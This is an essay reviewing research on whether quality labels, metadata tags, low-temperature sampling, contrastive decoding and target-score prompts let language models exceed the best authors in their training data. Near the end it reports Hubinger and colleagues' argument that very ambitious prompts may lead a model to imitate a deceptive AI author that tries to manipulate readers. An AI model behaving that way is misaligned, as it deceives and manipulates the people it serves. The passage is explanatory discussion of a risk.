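A tag can be useful even without an explanation of its meaning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small networks on invented biographies that gave each person's birth date, university, employer and other details. They measured how many bits of this information a network stored per parameter.

In one experiment, an eighth of the training text consisted of useful biographies, in which each person appeared 100 times. The rest was junk biographies in the same format, drawn from 100 million other people who each appeared too rarely for the network to learn about them. The junk cut the amount of useful information the network stored by up to a factor of 20, compared with training on the useful biographies alone. Putting the same special token before every useful biography shrank this reduction to a factor of two. When each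 person in the useful biographies appeared 300 times and the token was used, the junk no longer reduced the amount stored.

The token works like a domain name such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that a model can identify which domains are rich in knowledge without being told, and learn more from them. But in their data, useful facts differed from junk only in how often they recurred. When the junk repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, it did no harm even without a token. A model would presumably also prioritise a site that repeated the same falsehoods, so the experiment shows that a model can learn which sources contain facts worth memorising, but not that it can learn which sources are accurate.

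Krasheninnikov and colleagues came closer to testing trust in the usual sense by using tags to mark which definitions were reliable. According to *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), such tags help a model prioritize high-quality information during fine-tuning.

### Web addresses and other metadata

Developers can tag most web pages with metadata the pages already have, such as an address. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that a model trained on 60 billion tokens with detailed metadata matched one trained on 100 billion tokens without it. Coarse categories did not noticeably speed up training. A model trained with both a web address and a detailed quality score before each document performed only about as well as one trained without metadata, and it did not seem to use either tag consistently.

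Developers of recent models have adopted the method. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose training documents began with tags giving their type, language, domain and source. Later in training, the developers stopped training the model to predict the tags because they assumed it had already learned to use them.

Tags can also fail because users don't supply them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* tested this with artificial languages whose hidden structure the researchers controlled, and found that the benefit of training with tags depended on how much the prompt revealed about that structure. A plausible reason is that a model that can always get the source from a tag is trained less to infer it from the text. Given a short prompt without a tag, it may be worse at inferring what kind of text to write than a model that never had tags.

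### Choosing a better tag

In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence of how much a user gains by picking one tag over another, which a speed-up in training doesn't show. They had a language model grade documents from 1 to 5 and turned the grades into five labels from "low" to "high". They then continued training a 7.5-billion-parameter base model on about 106 billion tokens, with labels only on some of the mathematics and code, about 15% of the data.

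The table shows the percentage of problems solved on five of the eight benchmarks. MATH contains competition problems and MBPP contains short Python exercises. Every row except the first comes from the same trained model, and only the label in the prompt differs.

| Training and label in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP | MMLU | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 29.7 | 39.6 | 37.2 | 52.5 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
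| Labels in training, none in the prompt | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.3 | 52.1 | 49.2 | 46.8 |
| "Low" | 21.2 | 36.3 | 38.4 | 61.5 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| "Medium-low" | 32.4 | 43.5 | 46.5 | 61.5 | 49.7 | 50.4 |
| "Medium" | 39.9 | 49.7 | 46.8 | 61.3 | 50.7 | 52.2 |
| "Medium-high" | 41.2 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 59.9 | 50.8 | 53.1 |
| "High" | 43.9 | 46.6 | 42.8 | 59.4 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

The 6.3-point gain depended entirely on including a label in the prompt. Without one, the model did no better on average than a model with ordinary training. Cui and colleagues also report that labels let a model reach the same scores with up to 2.8 times less computation, again when the prompt included a label.

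Part of the gain comes from having a label at all, whatever quality it indicates. Only mathematics and code were labelled, so any label also prompts the model to write that kind of document. This probably explains why even "low" raised the MBPP score by more than nine points. Comparing the labels with one another avoids this problem. Moving from "low" to "medium-high" raised scores by 20 points on GSM8K, 15 on MATH, 12 on HumanEval and 2 on MMLU, but lowered the MBPP score by nearly 2.

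These differences are much larger than those expert personas usually produce, and they are in how often answers are correct rather than how impressive they seem. Cui and colleagues chose the best label using the test scores, which slightly inflates its result, but neighbouring labels did nearly as well.

Good labels also helped more consistently than expert personas. In a separate experiment with only mathematics data, the label "low" reduced the GSM8K score from 48.2% without a label to 28.7%, while the best label raised it only to 52.1%. On MATH, by contrast, "low" reduced the score by less than a point, and the best label raised it from 35.2% to 49.0%.

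Cui and colleagues also trained a version with written critiques, such as "Exceptional in all dimensions," in place of labels. It averaged 55.7% with the best of 50 critiques in the prompt. The model with ordinary training also improved with critiques, from 46.8% to 49.6%, though its training documents had none attached. Some of the 50 critiques were unflattering, so the improvement did not necessarily come from praise. Choosing the best of 50 by their scores on the same test also exaggerates the gain.

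### Why the top label was not the best

The "high" label came third on average, and it did worse still when Cui and colleagues trained on code alone. In that case, the model solved 36.0% of HumanEval with the "high" label and 44.8% with "medium-low". If the labels measured programming skill, "high" should have scored highest.

The grader scored writing style, expertise, educational value, density and accuracy of facts, and efficiency. A correct lesson on logic got only 3 out of 5 overall, partly because its examples were elementary. Only about 3.5% of the code documents got the top grade, and Cui and colleagues describe them as templated and stylistically narrow.

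Under the "high" label, the model wrote code in that style. Its MBPP programs averaged 1,474 characters, compared with 915 under "medium-low". 11.7% of the "high" programs failed because they could not import a library, compared with 4.1% of the "medium-low" ones. Many of these failed programs relied on outside libraries that the test system did not have, and might have worked on a programmer's own computer.

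An earlier version of the MBPP test shows how misleading such failures can be. The model scored 49.6% without a label and only 21.8% with "high", because under that label it gave functions more descriptive names than the test expected, such as "calculate_triangular_prism_volume" instead of "find_Volume". When the name was right, 53.9% of its programs passed, slightly more than without a label. Cui and colleagues then put the expected name in the prompt, and "high" beat no label by seven points. The table reports this later version.

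A model prompted with a label therefore produces text with whatever traits the documents with that label share. Developers who want correct programs would do better to label code by whether it runs.

### When the training text is already good

Labels can only help a model tell good text from bad if the training data contains both. Cui and colleagues found that labels produced average gains of only 0.8 to 1.7 points in post-training on three collections of worked answers. They attribute the small gains to the narrower range of quality in data that developers have already selected.

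Extra training on labelled data can also make a model worse. A 12-billion-parameter model trained on 18 trillion tokens scored 92.1% on GSM8K. Further training on mathematics documents lowered its score to 87.5% with labels and 78.3% without them.

To compare labels with filtering, Cui and colleagues trained models on labelled mathematics documents from the top grade only, the top two grades or the top three. Including grades below the top one helped at every amount of training. With the top grade alone, performance eventually declined, probably because the model was trained repeatedly on too few documents. This is good evidence against very strict filtering. But none of the sets included the two lowest grades, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model gains anything from the worst text, even with a label on it.

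## How far a prompt can raise quality

Three levels of quality determine how much a prompt can improve a model's work. The first is the default, which is what the model produces with an ordinary prompt. The second is the level of the best author in the training data, which is the highest the model can reach by faithful imitation. The third is the model's capability, which is the best work anyone can get from it by any method.

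A model's capability can be lower or higher than the best author's level. Karvonen's chess models learned from stronger players but did not reach their level. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero learned without human games and plays better than any person. Post-training on tasks with checkable answers is similar in that it rewards correct answers whether or not a person would have written them. The best author's level is therefore a clearer limit for base models than for assistants.

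In the example of the two kinds of programmer, the ideal predictor has this bug rate:

Bug rate = 10% + 50% × P(weak author | context)

Three correct functions lower the rate to 14%, five to 10.9%, and ten to 10.02%. More evidence of skill shrinks only the second term, so a prompt can lower the original default of 35% by at most 25 percentage points, and a default that is already competent by much less.

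Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove a general version of this limit in *Transcendence* (2024). They consider a model that has perfectly learned the combined output of several authors, all of whom answer the same questions equally often. If the model gives each answer as often as the authors do, its average score is the average of theirs, so it can't beat the best of them.

### Choosing the most probable output

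Sampling from a language model matches its predicted probabilities only at a temperature of 1. Lower temperatures favour the most probable output, which works like a majority vote among the writers the model learned to imitate.

Suppose each function has only one correct version. If every programmer makes different mistakes, the correct version gets the most votes even when the context implies a weak author, because weak programmers still write it 40% of the time. If they all make the same mistake, that mistake can get the most votes instead. The table shows the resulting bug rates.

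| Functions read | Faithful sampling | Most probable version, all bugs different | Most probable version, all bugs the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Three correct | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Three buggy | 60% | 0% | 100% |

When writers' mistakes are independent, choosing the most probable version helps more than any evidence of skill could. But the competence implied by the prompt can determine whether a mistake that writers share is more probable than the correct version.

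Zhang and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature beats the best author if and only if it would also do so by always choosing its most probable output. They identify two cases where the model is certain to beat the best author. In one, a single author knows the right answer but sometimes picks an answer at random. In the other, several authors are each right in their own area and guess at random elsewhere, and the test covers at least two of those areas. Neither case includes authors who share a misconception.

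*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested error cancellation with invented facts. The researchers created simulated experts who each knew a random share of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, then trained GPT-2 on the experts' writing. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly when it always chose the most probable answer. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' accuracy.

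### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on human play by training three 50-million-parameter models on Lichess games. The first was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training data included the moves and results but not the ratings. The researchers estimated each model's strength from 300 games it played against Stockfish.

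At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. By the Elo formula, a player rated 500 points above an opponent should score about 95%, so the first model was far stronger than any player in its training data. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not exceed that rating.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues examined 100 games by the first model. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 22.6% to 29.6%. The model's estimated chance of winning rose by only 2.2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably well until they blunder, and that the vote removes many of the blunders. Zhang and colleagues say their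 results show only that errors were removed, not that a model can find solutions no expert could.

They suggest that the third model failed to beat its teachers because its training games were less varied. A 1000-rated player may play like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player may not play like a 2000-rated player who does. In common positions, moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose. However, most positions after about move 16 occur only once in the data, so this measure leaves out much of the game.

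Another possibility is that a network of this size can't play much above a 1500 rating from a list of moves. Karvonen's larger model was the same size and never reached the average level of the players whose games it was trained on. Training a larger network on the same three sets of games would help separate the two explanations.

### Authors with different strengths

A model can also beat every author by following different authors on different subjects. Suppose one programmer has a bug rate of 10% on database functions and 60% on graphics functions, and another has the reverse. On an even mix of tasks, both average 35%. If each writes 90% of the functions in their stronger field, a faithful predictor has a bug rate of 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60%, or 15%, in both fields.

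This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues' proof, because these programmers don't write about the same things equally often. Abreu and colleagues show that, with two authors a and b, a faithful model can beat both only if

E[(rₐ − r_b) × (gₐ − g_b)] > 0

Here r is an author's expected score on a question, g is the probability that this author is the one who wrote about it, and E is the average over all questions. The condition is that, on the whole, people write more about what they do better.

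In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, each simulated expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mostly about those. With enough experts, the model answered almost every question correctly. It did worse as the experts wrote more about subjects they didn't know. The model probably chose the most likely answer each time, so the experts' errors cancelling out may also have helped.

On any one kind of task, the model in the programming example still can't get below the specialist's rate of 10%. The task itself also largely determines whose writing the model imitates. If a question about contract law already leads the model to imitate lawyers, telling it that it is a lawyer adds little. This may be one reason roles from the right field helped so little in Zheng and colleagues' experiments.

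### Pushing past the strongest authors

If a model represents skill as a direction in its activations, a researcher can try to push the activations further along that direction than the writing of any author in the training data would. Karvonen's chess skill vector barely improved normal play, and large multiples of it produced illegal moves.

Maia-3, the model of human chess players, would allow a cleaner test. It represents a player's rating as a mix of a weak vector and a strong one, on a scale that runs up to 5000. Monroe and colleagues put human ratings at roughly 500 to 3000, so the top human rating uses only 60% of the strong vector. A researcher could enter 4000 and use a chess engine to check whether the moves improve.

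There seems to be no published test of a chess model given a rating above those in its training data. Litman used only ratings within that range, and Maia-2, which Jiao and colleagues studied, has no setting above its top group of ratings. Maia-3 had no training examples with a rating of 4000, so at that setting it might make even fewer human mistakes, or it might play badly because the input is unfamiliar.

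A related method compares two models. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, used a language model with 13 billion parameters as the "expert" and one with 125 million as the "amateur". They wanted an alternative to choosing the most probable text, which tends to be short and repetitive in open-ended writing. *An Empirical Study On Contrastive Search And Contrastive Decoding* (2022) gives the rule, which chooses the token v with the highest value of

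log p(v | expert) − log p(v | amateur)

among tokens for which p(v | expert) is at least α times the probability of the expert's top choice.

The cut-off α prevents the method from overshooting. The table applies the rule to whole functions, with strong programmers as the expert and weak programmers as the amateur. The weak programmers often write an ordinary bug, while the strong ones occasionally write an elaborate bug that few weak programmers would write.

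| Version | Strong programmers | Weak programmers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 40% | 2.25 |
| Ordinary bug | 8% | 59.9% | 0.13 |
| Elaborate bug | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |

Without a cut-off, the rule chooses the elaborate bug because it is the most distinctive thing strong programmers write. With α set to 0.1, the rule considers only versions that strong programmers write at least 9% of the time, which leaves just the correct one. Cui and colleagues' "high" quality label similarly favoured what was typical of top-graded code over what worked.

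Li and colleagues report that contrastive decoding produced better Wikipedia text, news and stories than four other strong methods did with the larger model, according to both human and automatic evaluations. Contrasting a larger model with a smaller one can therefore remove faults that smaller models have more often. The evaluations don't show that the text was better than the best human writing in the training data, or that the method makes answers more correct.

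### Asking for a higher score than any in the data

A more direct way to ask for exceptional work is to state a score. In reinforcement learning, an agent's return is the sum of the rewards it receives for its actions. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style model on recorded attempts at a task, with each step labelled with the return the agent collected from then on. They then entered a desired return and had the model predict the actions. They describe the desired return as a prompt that specifies how expert the behaviour should be.

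The table compares this method with plain imitation, which has no target score. The figures are averages for three simulated walking robots, calculated from the paper's results, on a scale where 100 is an expert's score.

| Recorded attempts | Plain imitation | High target score |
|---|---|---|
| All from one moderately skilled agent | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| From an agent's training, up to moderate skill | 22.9 | 62.0 |
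| Half moderately skilled, half expert | 58.7 | 100.8 |

A high target raised the model's performance to about the level of the best part of the data when the data contained a mixture of skill levels, but it didn't help when one moderately skilled agent had produced all the data. The mixture account predicts this result, which is strong evidence that stating a level of skill can raise quality if the training data shows what that level means.

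Chen, Lu and colleagues also set target scores above the best recorded attempt. They concluded from the video game Seaquest that the method can sometimes extrapolate, but the model's score was only 2.5% of a professional player's, so there was plenty of room to improve on poor play. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that performance usually follows the target until the target nears the best return in the data, then drops sharply when the target goes higher. Even so, *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that researchers generally start with a target above the theoretical maximum.

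### When a score request works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out when asking for a return produces it. Their starting point is Bayes' rule:

P(action | situation, return) = P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action) / P(return | situation)

The model takes the actions in its data and gives more weight to those that tended to precede the requested return. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that this works under three conditions:

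- The requested return occurs in the data, with probability at least α, from every starting point.
- The same action in the same situation nearly always has the same result, with exceptions of probability at most ε.
- The target falls by the amount of each reward received.

With H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall from the requested return is then at most ε(1/α + 2)H². If there is no randomness and the data includes the best possible return, however rarely, requesting that return gives the best possible behaviour. The proof assumes unlimited data and does not cover returns that never occur in the data, because α is then zero.

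Asking for a better result can produce a worse one when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. Only the second action can give 1, so a model asked for a reward of 1 always chooses it and gets 0.01 on average. If asked for 0.99, the model would choose the first action and get 0.99. A request for exceptional work can similarly lead a model to imitate people who guessed and were lucky.

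Learning from rare successes also requires a great deal of data. In an example with no randomness from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, learning the better first action in a task of H steps takes on the order of 10^(H/2) recorded attempts, or about ten billion for 20 steps. Methods that estimate the value of each action avoid this problem. They can also combine the good parts of different attempts, which score requests can't do in general, even with unlimited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that the best attempts in the data fundamentally limit what score requests can achieve.

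Later studies support that conclusion. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) found in a simple experiment that the Decision Transformer had limited ability to choose better actions than it had seen in a given situation. According to *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), imitating successful attempts improves behaviour cautiously, and may improve it too little when actions have little influence on success.

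Language models also need training text of varied quality to learn to use quality labels. *Emergency Preemption Without Online Exploration* (2026) found a similar need in a Decision Transformer trained to control traffic signals for emergency vehicles. The model learned to use targets when it trained on a mixture of expert, noisy and random behaviour. When it trained only on expert behaviour, it failed to respond properly to other targets.

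### Asking for better work than any person's

A user might also ask a language model for work that no person has yet done. Hubinger and colleagues argue that the model may not produce such work even when it has the ability. If no one alive could plausibly write a certain proof, a model that predicts present-day text will predict something else.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this by giving GPT-3.5 the heading "A full solution to the AI alignment problem". Alignment means making AI systems behave as people intend. The model wrote that there was no single solution. When they added to the heading that this was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the report presented a full solution. Each prompt produced only one sample, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the second was the best the model could produce. The change in heading made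 the text more ambitious, but there is no evidence that it improved the research.

Asking for a document dated in the future might make stronger work a more plausible continuation. Hubinger and colleagues thought that such dates had little effect on GPT-3.5, which mostly wrote like someone in the present. They suggest training on text tagged with its true date and web address, so that a future date would affect the output more. The model may also treat the date as false and continue the text as fiction or as a longer prompt.

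A prompt that sets a very high standard can also change who the likely author is. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990 the players would probably have been people, but by 2022 at least one would almost certainly have been a computer.

The effect can be large even if AI systems write little of the training text. Suppose they write 1% of the documents on some subject, and one in 100 of their documents reaches a certain standard, while one in a million documents by people does. The odds are then about 100 to 1 that a document of that standard was written by an AI.

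A prompt that implies an AI author could raise the quality of the output, up to the model's own capability, since the best author in the data need not be human. Hubinger and colleagues worry more about the AI author's goals. If the model predicts what a deceptive AI would write, its answer may be an attempt to manipulate the reader, and even a rough imitation could be dangerous. This is an argument about possible future models, not an experimental finding.

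They therefore recommend asking for no more than the model can do. A developer could write a series of prompts that imply increasingly exceptional work, measure the results and stop when they no longer improve. Beyond that point, a more ambitious prompt makes the model more likely to predict text by an AI author, without improving the work. The same procedure would help with prompts that request a score, where performance can peak when the requested score is near the best return in the data.

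### Fewer errors or new skill

A model can play much stronger chess than the players it learned from, using only moves they might have found. Much of a weak player's trouble comes from blunders, so cancelling out those errors raises the model's rating without requiring it to understand anything the players didn't. Score requests and quality labels mostly bring out the better behaviour already in the data.

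Abreu and colleagues tested whether a model could answer questions that none of their simulated experts could. For example, one expert might know which country a person comes from, and another might know that country's capital. To name the capital of the person's country, a model has to combine the two facts. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the separate facts and on 80,000 combined facts, each of which a single expert could have worked out.

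The model answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple shortcut based on which facts occur together. Varying the wording of the training text raised the model's accuracy to 37%. These results are modest evidence that imitation can produce answers that no author could have given.

Accuracy rose to over 60% when the model first wrote down the intermediate fact, such as the country. Abreu and colleagues point out that this splits the problem into two questions, each of which a different expert could have answered. Getting a model to write out its reasoning can therefore help it outperform every individual author, even if the prompt doesn't imply a more skilled one. Their experiments don't test whether a model can discover skills that no author has.
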